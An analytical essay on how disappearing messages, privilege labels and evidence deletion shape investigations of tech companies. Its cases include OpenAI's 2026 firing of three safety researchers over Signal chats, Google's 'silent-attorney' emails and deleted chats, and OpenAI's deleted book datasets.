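In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, sent a 52-page memo about Sam Altman to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman, which it did that November.

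Steven Molo, one of Elon Musk's lawyers, questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on October 1, 2025. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent it by a form of disappearing email and said he had worried that it would leak. When Molo asked what he feared would happen if it did, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern." He gave a more specific reason for not sending the memo to Altman, saying that if Altman had become aware of the discussions with the independent directors, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

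The memo relied on other people's messages. The directors had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he got most or all of them from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Some showed texts between Altman and Greg Brockman. If Altman and Brockman had set those texts to disappear after a day, Sutskever could have used them only if someone had copied them within that day.

A copy of the memo survived Sutskever's precaution and became an exhibit at the deposition. He had also written a memo criticizing Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

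By the time of the deposition, Sutskever could not remember when the directors had asked for the memo or exactly what they had said. The surviving copy also helped Altman's side, because Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, used it to test a claim about safety. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, thought about the company's deployment safety board. This appears to be the episode Murati described in her own deposition. Sutskever told Eddy that he had relied on Murati's account without speaking to Kwon and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." Altman's side would have found it much harder to challenge what the directors had read if the memo had vanished.

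Sutskever's fear was reasonable, since he was accusing the man who ran the company. But he needed secrecy mainly until the directors had decided what to do. He could have kept the accusations secret until then by sending the directors a short-lived link and leaving a sealed copy with a lawyer.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Three years later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after looking for a leak. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought, and they were urging OpenAI not to adopt designs that would make such monitoring harder.

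On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of the leak and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the break-in, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

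The security officers saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information. In an October 9 statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said the three had violated "clear policies" and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter the day before. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details,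 according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it did not tell him what he had said wrong or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He told the Journal that the company had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. The two accounts are compatible because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with its inquiry, and Korbak had talked to Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's Slack. Korbak defended disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

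Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations," according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he shared it with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it and he had removed the company's secrets. Both he and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them.

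Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In a post quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she wrote that the company had given her the access for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's inbox with her own. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but the company has not publicly explained what it did object to.

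### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Both sides accept that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt and that unapproved use of Signal was part of OpenAI's case. They also agree, at least in public, on the main requests in the researchers' letter, which were to bring in outside safety assessors, keep models' reasoning monitorable and protect open discussion with outside researchers.

They disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information, which all three deny, and about OpenAI's motive. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni thinks it fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI," the Associated Press (2026) reported.

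OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the researchers mishandled or what the further breach of trust was. Describing a leak can reveal more of the secret, which may be a good reason for silence, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation. If so, OpenAI gave its reasons in conversations that left no record, the same practice it had faulted the employees for. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over another alleged leak, knew the allegation and could respond to it. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

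It is also unclear how many messages had disappeared by the time the officers looked, and whether other OpenAI employees had used Signal with outside evaluators and kept their jobs. If using Signal this way was common and OpenAI punished only these critics, the researchers' suspicion about its motive becomes much more plausible, but if it was rare, their claim that they acted within the company's norms is weaker.

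OpenAI could have made a stronger argument for its rule than any in its October 9 statement. By late summer, it could reasonably expect lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in, so it probably had a duty to preserve messages about it. If Korbak and Greenblatt discussed METR's inquiry on Signal with a timer on, they may have deleted evidence that OpenAI needed to keep. This would justify ordering staff to turn the timer off. Whether it would justify firing someone depends on whether OpenAI had given a clear order, and the researchers' letter describes OpenAI's internal policies as still developing during the investigation.

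### What has happened since

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications." OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta could well ask for messages between OpenAI's staff and METR's investigators, but any sent only on Signal may no longer exist.

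On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI promised them "deep access," including discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. According to thezvi, the assessors also have no access to Slack.

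These terms make lasting messages more valuable to an employee. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager dismissed her warning about a model. If she sent the warning in a message that has since disappeared, and OpenAI won't confirm her account, Apollo may be unable to publish that account. All three dismissed researchers criticized the agreements as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

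By late November, no lawsuit over the dismissals themselves appeared to have become public.

### California's limits on access to personal accounts

Section 980 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring or asking employees to hand over usernames or passwords for personal social media, open those accounts in the employer's presence, or reveal what is in them. The section defines social media to include instant messages, texts and email, so on its face it covers Signal.

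As an exception, an employer keeps any existing right to ask an employee to disclose personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking. It may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A company looking for the source of a leak would naturally rely on this exception.

Whether it covered OpenAI's requests depends on facts that are not public, including what the security officers asked for, how much of each phone they looked at, and why they thought each person's chats were relevant. Lawyers could also argue over whether an exception for divulging messages extends to opening an app while an officer watches.

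OpenAI had earlier cited section 980 in the *New York Times* copyright case, when the newspaper asked for direct messages that employees had sent on X. OpenAI argued that the section barred it from requesting access to their accounts, so it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of the messages. The magistrate judge disagreed, according to SDNY Blog. She read the section as a ban on demanding continued access to personal accounts as a condition of employment. In her view, it did not stop OpenAI from collecting messages that employees had sent for work. Otherwise, California companies could "permanently hide otherwise discoverable messages" by sending them through personal accounts. No earlier case had considered whether the section could block work-related discovery in federal court.

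OpenAI's argument in that case does not necessarily conflict with its later request to see phones, because the exception applies to misconduct investigations and the judge had already rejected OpenAI's broader reading. Under the ruling, employees who move a work conversation to a personal account may not keep it out of a lawsuit, because a court may order the company to ask for any messages that still exist.

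### Meta's attempt to exclude a whistleblower

A company may also try to use missing evidence against an employee who testifies. In 2026, state attorneys general planned to call a Meta whistleblower in a federal trial in California over claims that social media is addictive. Meta asked the judge to bar the whistleblower's testimony as a sanction against the states for spoliation, which means destroying or failing to preserve evidence. The judge refused on the eve of the trial and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness," according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

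The ruling should reassure whistleblowers somewhat, since Meta failed to silence a witness this way. But the judge's phrase was about Meta's tactics, and a company that acted earlier and had a stronger claim might do better. Even if a judge lets a whistleblower testify, the company's lawyers may be able to ask her in front of the jury what she deleted and why.

### What deletion costs the employee

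An employee who did nothing wrong may need a deleted message more than anyone else. Suppose an engineer writes to an outside evaluator on Signal, "I can't discuss the design, but ask to see the June test results," with messages set to disappear after a day. A month later, the design appears in the press, and her employer asks to see the chat. Her message would have shown that she refused to discuss the design, but the security officer finds an empty chat with the timer on, and the evaluator's copy is gone too. She and the evaluator can both say what she wrote, but two people who had leaked the design would also deny it.

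Uncertainty about what a deleted message said usually helps a company in court, but it hurts an employee in a leak investigation. Her employer runs the investigation and decides the outcome, and California employers can generally dismiss people without proving misconduct. If she then sues, perhaps under a whistleblower statute, she will need evidence of what she said and why she lost her job. Much of that evidence may be on company systems she can no longer access.

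Balesni could face this problem. If OpenAI authorized him in writing to talk to Greenblatt, the authorization is probably on its own systems. If the copy of the proposal he sent survives, it would show whether he had removed the company's secrets. He has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns, though he expects it won't. If it does raise a concern about a message that has disappeared, he will have to answer from memory.

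## Does copying in a lawyer make a message privileged?

Even when a message survives, a company can refuse to hand it over if attorney-client privilege covers it. Copying in a lawyer or writing "privileged" at the top is not enough to make a message privileged. The writer must have wanted legal advice. But the other side can't read a message the company has withheld, so even a baseless label can keep it hidden for months, or permanently if nobody challenges it.

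### How courts treat messages with mixed purposes

Many company messages mix business and legal questions. A manager may ask whether withdrawing a product would cost too much and whether it would break a contract. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set a generous test for such cases in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). A whistleblower suing KBR, a defense contractor, wanted the files from KBR's investigation of possible breaches of its own code of conduct. The trial judge ordered KBR to disclose them, partly because regulations and company policy would have led it to investigate anyway, according to WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege*. The appeals court threw out the order, holding that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation.

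A Washington trial court had earlier ruled that when nonlawyers write to each other and copy a lawyer, the document is generally not privileged because they did not write it "primarily for legal advice." Under that wording, a judge has to decide whether the business purpose or the legal one mattered more. The appeals court's test doesn't require this ranking, so it protects more messages. However, it binds only federal courts in Washington, and most leading AI developers are based in California, where a judge may require legal advice to be the main purpose.

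### Three versions of one email

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, who finds that a safety filter is failing, first emails only her manager: "The filter let through 14 of 200 dangerous requests last night. We should withdraw the product." Nobody is asking for legal advice, so the email is not privileged. If it is relevant to a lawsuit and still exists, the company must hand it over.

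In a second version, she sends her manager the same two sentences but copies in a company lawyer, writes "Privileged" at the top and adds "please advise." The lawyer never replies. This email is probably not privileged either, because she is really asking her manager for a business decision. The lawyer's silence doesn't prove that, though, since the lawyer may have phoned her, or read the email and seen no legal problem. If the engineer testified that she wanted to know whether the law required a recall, a judge might accept the privilege claim, especially in Washington.

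In the third version, she writes only to the lawyer: "The filter let through 14 of 200 dangerous requests last night. Do our contracts oblige us to tell customers?" This message is privileged as long as the company keeps it confidential, though the test result itself is not. The message leaves out her view that the company should withdraw the product. If she never wrote that down elsewhere, an investigator would have to rely on her memory.

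### The motion on "silent-attorney" emails

Google employees sent many emails like the second version. In March 2022, the Justice Department and several states asked Judge Amit Mehta, who was hearing the search case, to sanction Google and make it produce every withheld email that a copied lawyer had not answered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) alleged that Google had trained staff to disguise business emails by adding a lawyer, a privilege label and a vague request for advice. A 2015 orientation slide listed these steps. In 2016, a course on Google's revenue-sharing contracts told staff to include the legal department in "any written communication" about them. Google repeated this instruction in September 2019, six days after the Justice Department's first formal demand for documents.

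The motion gave many examples. A product manager updating two supervisors on talks with the phone maker LG began with "Kate – please advise as needed," but Kate Lee, the lawyer, never replied. Another employee asked whether someone could add a lawyer to a thread and "make it ACP [attorney-client privileged] by asking for advice." A vice president copied in a lawyer because his message would contain "trigger words," and the lawyer didn't reply in about 25 further emails. When the department searched for phrases such as "please advise" near the first names of just five lawyers, it found 9,329 documents, all of which Google had already produced.

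Google (2022) replied that the department had misread three slides out of more than 4.5 million documents. In training, Google had told employees that marking a document privileged "does not make it so" and that "you can't fake it." The orientation slide came from a section on user privacy, where staff often need legal advice. Google's lawyers had helped draft the revenue-sharing contracts and had to approve the final versions, so it made sense to keep them informed. Google also said it had trained its document reviewers not to treat a label or a lawyer's name as proof of privilege.

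Google's training stated the law correctly in these passages. But the slide on contracts told staff to include the legal department in everything they wrote on the subject, even when they had no question to ask. An employee could remember the general rule and still follow the more specific instruction. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, testified that he included lawyers when he needed their advice. But he had asked a colleague who was not a lawyer for an update on a business partner "in a privileged separate email."

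The two sides also disagreed about how many documents were involved. In June 2021, the department had challenged 81,122 withheld documents on which a lawyer appeared only in the copy line. Google estimated that about 140,000 documents fitted the motion's description, including those it had already handed over. It had produced more than 111,000 of them in full, mostly before anyone complained, and nearly 10,000 with redactions. It was still withholding about 18,000 in full. Google suggested that the department's figure of 81,122 included threads in which the lawyer had replied.

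Mehta called the practice "eyebrow raising" in April 2022 but doubted he could punish it, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. He had Google give him a random sample of 210 of the roughly 21,000 emails then in dispute so he could read them privately. On May 12, he refused to impose sanctions but ordered a new review, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Loses Bid to Sanction Google for Withholding Documents* (2022).

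*The Sound of Silent Attorneys*, the law firm Proskauer's account of the hearing, explains his reasoning. Mehta thought the practice resembled spoliation, with the important difference that the emails still existed and Google was producing them. Google had dropped its claim to 26 of the 210 sampled emails. Mehta considered about three-quarters of the other 184 clearly privileged. He needed more context to judge the rest, but saw no bad faith in Google's claims. By then, Google had released about 5,000 more emails and was still withholding some 16,000. If the sample's 12 percent error rate held, about 1,920 of those were not privileged either. Mehta ordered Google to recheck any of the 16,000 it had not already rechecked, as carefully as it had checked the sample.

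The sample counts against the department's proposed rule, because most of the emails with silent lawyers appeared to be privileged. It also shows how unreliable Google's own review was, since Google dropped about one in eight of its claims once a judge was going to read the emails. In later filings quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, the department said that Google gave up those 26 emails after several rounds of review, "when it was clear it would be held accountable."

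Google eventually released many documents it had first called privileged. It re-reviewed its silent-attorney emails and released about 10,000 before the final dispute, then the further 5,000, according to Proskauer's *The Sound of "Silent Attorneys"* (2022). Mehta's August 2024 opinion put the total at tens of thousands of records, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. In the separate ad tech case, Google withdrew or reduced its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents, according to Edelman.

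### What Pichai and Walker said under oath

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote "Attorney Client Privileged" at the top of an email to Susan Wojcicki, who was not a lawyer, about an upcoming press story. He added "Kent pls advice," addressing Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. Walker apparently never replied. Google withheld the email until the Justice Department challenged it.

At the Epic trial in November 2023, Pichai acknowledged that he sometimes marked documents as privileged, according to Reuters' *Alphabet CEO, in Play store trial, acknowledges some materials not retained* (2023). Sean Hollister, covering the trial live for *The Verge*, reported that Pichai had done so when he wasn't seeking legal advice, "just so the emails weren't forwarded." Pichai also testified in the search trial that he had sometimes used the label "to indicate it's confidential," according to BNN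 Bloomberg's *Google's Pichai Refutes DOJ Allegations of Deleting Evidence*.

Walker testified that he had never heard the phrase "fake privilege," which one of Google's lawyers had used in a chat to describe the practice, Hollister reported. He believed most employees understood that a label was not enough to make a message privileged, but said it was "possible some people did not." He also said employees thought of "privilege" as similar to "confidential," according to the *Irish Times* reprint of Streitfeld's investigation.

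That explanation is believable for many employees, and Mehta said in January 2022 that reflexive labeling was not unusual in corporate America. It is less convincing for a chief executive whose company listed more than 1,000 in-house lawyers in the search case alone. It also doesn't explain the message about "trigger words," because its author seems to have known why he wanted a lawyer on the thread.

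Other judges were harsher than Mehta had been in 2022. On December 1, 2023, James Donato, the judge in the Epic case, called Google's "bogus" privilege claims and its destruction of evidence a "frontal assault on the administration of justice," according to *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends* (Albarazi, 2023). At an August 2024 hearing, Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the ad tech case, spoke of a "clear abuse" of the privilege, according to Edelman. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, by Edelman, also quotes her as saying that such misuse "may well be sanctionable."

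### Why a weak label still works

A company that claims privilege has to prove it. But first the other side has to spot a bad claim in the privilege log, which lists each withheld document with a short description. One common entry in Google's log read "Email seeking legal advice of counsel regarding contract interpretation." That could equally describe a real question to a lawyer or a business email with a lawyer copied in.

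Challenging such entries takes a lot of work. In a privacy lawsuit over Google's advertising auctions, the plaintiffs challenged 5,470 of the nearly 10,500 entries in Google's logs. The judge denied their request for the time being and ordered further proceedings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re October 21, 2022 Discovery Dispute re Google's Privilege Assertions*. If each challenge took a lawyer only five minutes to prepare, all of them would take more than 450 hours. The company has legal costs too. Google said its outside lawyers and the contract lawyers they supervised had spent more than 21,000 hours on privilege work in the search case by March 2022. Google could afford that, but a family suing a chatbot company might not be able to pay for even 450 hours.

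Delay can hurt the side seeking a message as much as expense can. On November 15, 2021, the Justice Department challenged Google's redactions in an email about revenue-sharing agreements with phone carriers. Google released the full text on January 13, 2022, about a month after the department had questioned all three Google witnesses who were on the thread. To ask them about the redacted passages, the department would have had to question them again.

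A privilege label can also stop a warning from spreading inside the company. Pichai used the label to stop people from forwarding his emails. If an engineer marks her safety warning as privileged for the same reason, her manager may hesitate to pass it to the safety board or a director, even though a company's leaders can normally read its privileged messages.

A message wrongly labeled privileged is still much more useful than a deleted one to someone trying to reconstruct a decision later. A judge can read it privately and order its release, or the company can choose to disclose it.

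### Incident reviews and red-team reports

After a serious AI incident, engineers want to know what went wrong, and lawyers want to know whether anyone can sue. If lawyers lead the review to advise the company, *Kellogg* gives the company a strong argument for keeping the review private. In a second opinion in the same dispute, *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, Judge Wilkins (2015) repeated the Supreme Court's rule that privilege covers confidential employee communications in investigations led by company lawyers. It extends to nonlawyers acting as the lawyers' agents, so it can cover engineers' interviews and reports.

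According to Hughes Hubbard's *Righting the Ship*, the trial judge in *Kellogg* refused to protect KBR's investigation because the company carried it out under regulations and its own policy. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, so a statute requiring AI developers to investigate incidents would not by itself make the resulting files available in a lawsuit. Lawmakers who want outsiders to see the findings would have to require a report to a regulator or the public.

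The same test applies to a red-team report, in which testers describe their attempts to make a model behave dangerously. If a lawyer commissions the tests to advise on the company's liability, the report is probably privileged. If the safety team orders them before every release and sends a lawyer a copy, it probably isn't, for the same reason as the engineer's second email.

A company can also claim "work product" protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, but this is harder for routine reviews. The Justice Department's 2022 motion cites a 1987 ruling that work product does not include documents prepared in the regular course of business, even when a lawsuit seems likely. A developer that writes the same kind of report after every incident would struggle to show that it prepared one of them specifically for litigation.

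Courts can also separate technical work from the legal advice around it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2025) sought Google's internal analyses of how feasible it would be to sell parts of its ad tech business, which the department said nonlegal employees had been working on since at least 2020. After a hearing on May 30, 2025, the court ordered Google to produce material. Google (2025) told the court it had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and would redact privileged passages it believed the order did not cover. An AI developer could face a similar order for engineers' estimates of how long a safety fix would take, even if lawyers had used those estimates in their advice.

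Privilege depends on confidentiality, so it also gives developers a reason not to show reviews to outside evaluators. One solution is to conduct two separate reviews. Engineers would investigate and report to staff, evaluators and regulators on what happened, who objected and what should change. Lawyers would analyze the company's liability. This would help a later investigator only if the engineers included their disagreements in their own report instead of telling only the lawyers.

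### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

OpenAI has used privilege to withhold its reasons for deleting two datasets of pirated books. Judge Sidney Stein (2026) recounts in *Opinion & Order* that an OpenAI employee downloaded the books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. The company used them to make the datasets, Books1 and Books2, and then trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. Authors who later sued for copyright infringement wanted to know why. If they proved that OpenAI had infringed willfully, damages could rise from $750 to $150,000 per work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*.

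OpenAI's explanation for deleting the datasets changed during the lawsuit. In March 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use," and repeated this in April. In January 2025, Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer testifying on the company's behalf, said lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then told him not to answer further questions about it. In June, OpenAI tried to withdraw the two earlier statements and replace them with versions that did not mention non-use. By the end of July, it was saying it did not believe there were any nonprivileged reasons for the deletion.

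Magistrate Judge Ona Wang first ordered OpenAI to turn over most of the employee communications about the deletion that the company had claimed were privileged. On November 24, 2025, she ordered it to turn over its communications with in-house lawyers too, writing that they were "likely probative of willfulness," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege by disclosing one of its reasons for the deletion and repeatedly changing its position. She also treated OpenAI's denial of willful infringement as a claim that it had acted in good faith.

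At a hearing in January 2026, Stein told OpenAI that its changes of position were "not a good look," as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports. But on February 6, he set aside the November order. He held that OpenAI had revealed no legal advice by saying "non-use" and had always claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers about the deletion. He also distinguished denying willfulness, which the authors had to prove, from asserting that OpenAI had believed its conduct was legal, which OpenAI had promised not to argue.

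The authors had also argued that privilege did not apply because the communications furthered a crime. Wang read a sample of them privately and rejected the argument, since OpenAI had discussed deleting the datasets only after the alleged crime of downloading the books. Stein agreed. OpenAI had recovered versions of both datasets and given them to the authors, which helped its case, although the authors say those versions are incomplete.

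### What privilege leaves an investigator

Stein also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had improperly told Trinh not to answer a question about nonprivileged facts. The authors had already learned what OpenAI deleted, roughly when, and who was involved in the decision, but they still could not read what its lawyers had advised.

Someone investigating an AI safety decision would be in much the same position. The investigator could demand the test results, the release date and the names of the people who approved the model, and could ask the engineer under oath whether she had thought the filter was safe. But if the engineer had explained her objections only while asking a lawyer for advice, nobody could make her or the company reveal what she wrote.

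However, a company can't rely on its lawyers' advice as a defense and also keep that advice secret. According to Murati, Altman claimed that a new model was exempt from safety review. If OpenAI defended that claim in court by citing its lawyers' advice, it would probably have to disclose the advice. If it cited test results instead, it could probably withhold the advice and any message in which Altman passed it on to Murati.

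## Do court penalties deter deletion?

A judge can still read a message that a company has wrongly called privileged, but if the message no longer exists, the judge can only decide whether and how to penalize the company. Three federal judges considered whether to penalize Google for deleting chats. One found that Google had meant to keep evidence from its opponents and penalized the company. The other two criticized Google severely but imposed no penalty.

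### The penalty in the Epic case

Google's lawyers told Judge James Donato that the company had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence and that the plaintiffs had not shown any harm. According to Edelman, Donato said at the January 2023 hearing that there was "little doubt" that the chats could have contained relevant evidence. In his March 28 ruling, Donato found that Google had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the chats, which allowed him to impose the severe remedies in Rule 37(e).

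The judge refused to impose the most severe penalty, a judgment against Google without a trial on the merits, writing that the case would "not be decided on the basis of lost Chat communications." He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees for bringing the issue to court. He put off any other penalty until both sides had finished gathering evidence, because the plaintiffs would then know better what was missing.

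That other penalty was a jury instruction. On December 11, 2023, before the jurors began deliberating, Donato told them that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavorable to Google. A mandatory instruction would have required them to treat the chats as unfavorable whatever they thought of the other evidence. They would still have had to decide how much an unfavorable message of unknown content proved about Google's power over app stores.

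The jury found for Epic on every question the same day, after less than four hours. Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed, because the jurors answered questions about markets and contracts and did not have to say what they inferred from the chats. Epic sought an injunction, not damages, so the inference could not have increased an award. In a later order upholding the verdict, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" substantive business communications.

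Google's appeal was mainly about other matters, such as how to define the market and whether Epic's earlier lawsuit against Apple had already settled that. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict and Donato's injunction on July 31, 2025.

### Why two judges imposed no penalty

When Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the search case on August 5, 2024, he wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. The plaintiffs had asked him to presume that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google and that its business justifications were pretexts. He declined because other evidence had already convinced him that Google broke the law, so the presumptions would not have changed his conclusion. He added that he was not condoning Google's conduct, and that a company that leaves it to employees to preserve evidence does so "at its own peril."

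Mehta also warned that Google might not be so lucky next time, but eight months later it again avoided a penalty for failing to preserve evidence. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the ad tech business. She described misuse of privilege and a systemic disregard of the rules on preserving evidence, but said she did not need to draw an adverse inference because the testimony and the surviving documents had proved the case.

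An adverse inference helps a court decide a disputed fact. If a judge already believes that Google broke the law, the judge gains nothing by presuming that a lost chat would have shown the same thing. The presumption could even weaken the ruling by giving Google another point to appeal. The milder remedies in Rule 37(e) have a similar limit. They may go no further than necessary to cure the harm that the lost evidence caused the other side, and little of that harm remains once a plaintiff has won.

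Donato had to choose a jury instruction before anyone knew who would win, whereas Mehta and Brinkema sat without juries and could decide liability first. The ad tech case might have gone to a jury too, but before trial Google paid the government's entire claim for damages, about $2.3 million, and Brinkema then ruled that she would hear the case alone. Avoiding a jury might be worth that much to a company worried about how jurors would view its missing chats.

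The two judges' reasoning is weaker for the claims that Google won. Mehta found that Google had no monopoly over search advertising as a whole, and Brinkema rejected a claim about the networks through which advertisers buy space. An inference could in theory have helped the plaintiffs on these claims, but probably not much, because the claims depended largely on how to define a market and measure Google's share of it. Those questions can't be settled with a few candid chats.

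A judge might also penalize deletion to deter other companies, even when the plaintiff has won. But the committee that wrote the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) cared more about curing harm and about companies that were keeping far too much data for fear of sanctions. Judges who follow the rule closely will tend to focus on what the plaintiff needs to win its case, and may give little weight to deterrence.

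### What the remedies required

After finding a company liable, a court can order it to change how it does business, for example by keeping its executives' messages for several years, whether or not anyone sues. Donato's October 2024 injunction doesn't require this of Google. It governs how Google runs its app store and requires it to let rival stores in. Mehta's September 2025 judgment mainly covers Google's contracts with phone makers and browser companies and the search data it must share with competitors.

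By then, Google had made saving chats the default across the company. Except where a particular lawsuit requires it to preserve messages, that default is largely Google's own choice, and it could again shorten how long it keeps chats. A court order would have been harder to undo and would also have covered the years between lawsuits, when a company may lawfully delete messages about a decision nobody has yet challenged.

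### Did deletion pay?

On one reading, the penalties for deletion were small. The only direct ones in the three cases were the legal fees in Epic's case and whatever effect the instruction had on the jury. Mehta found that Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, so a bill for one motion and a hearing could hardly have influenced how it protected that business. The same deletion also covered many lawsuits, so the fees in one case have to be weighed against whatever Google gained in all of them.

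Deletion can also be seen as a failure, because Google lost all three cases anyway. It also spent years defending its conduct over the chats, and three judges publicly attacked its honesty or its practices. Some of the financial cost may not appear in any court order. Google settled with the states and consumers in the app store litigation for $700 million, and a finding that it had destroyed evidence must have weakened its position in those talks, though nobody outside them knows by how much.

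A company that loses a case can still avoid some of the remedies sought against it. Mehta refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and no one can check whether the missing chats would have changed his mind.

An example with invented numbers shows why both readings can be reasonable. Suppose a company with damaging internal chats will lose $1 billion if a court rules against it. It has a 70 percent chance of losing if it keeps the chats, and a 50 percent chance if it deletes them and nobody finds out.

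The other side has a 60 percent chance of discovering the deletion. If it does, the company pays $2 million in legal fees. In a quarter of those cases, the judge also gives the jury an adverse inference instruction, which raises the company's chance of losing to 80 percent.

If the company keeps the chats, its expected loss is 0.70 × $1,000 million, or $700 million. If it deletes them, the chance of an adverse inference is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 percent, so its overall chance of losing is (0.85 × 0.50) + (0.15 × 0.80), or 54.5 percent. Its expected loss is then $545 million, plus about $1 million in expected fees.

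Now suppose the chats were harmless, so the company would have had a 50 percent chance of losing if it had kept them.

| Company's choice | Expected cost if the chats were damaging | Expected cost if the chats were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chats | $700 million | $500 million |
| Delete the chats | $546 million | $546 million |

Deletion costs the same in both columns because the judge and jury can't tell which kind of chats the company deleted. Compared with keeping the chats, deleting them saves the company $154 million if they were damaging and costs it $46 million if they were harmless. A company that deletes everything after 24 hours doesn't know which lawsuits will come. On these numbers, its policy saves money on average if the chats would be damaging in more than about 23 percent of lawsuits.

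In this example, doubling the fees would make almost no difference. If the chats were damaging, deleting them would have an expected cost of $681 million even if the judge gave the instruction every time the other side discovered the deletion, which is still slightly less than the cost of keeping them. Judgments against the company could remove the advantage of deletion on their own, but only if judges entered them in about two-thirds of the cases in which the deletion was discovered.

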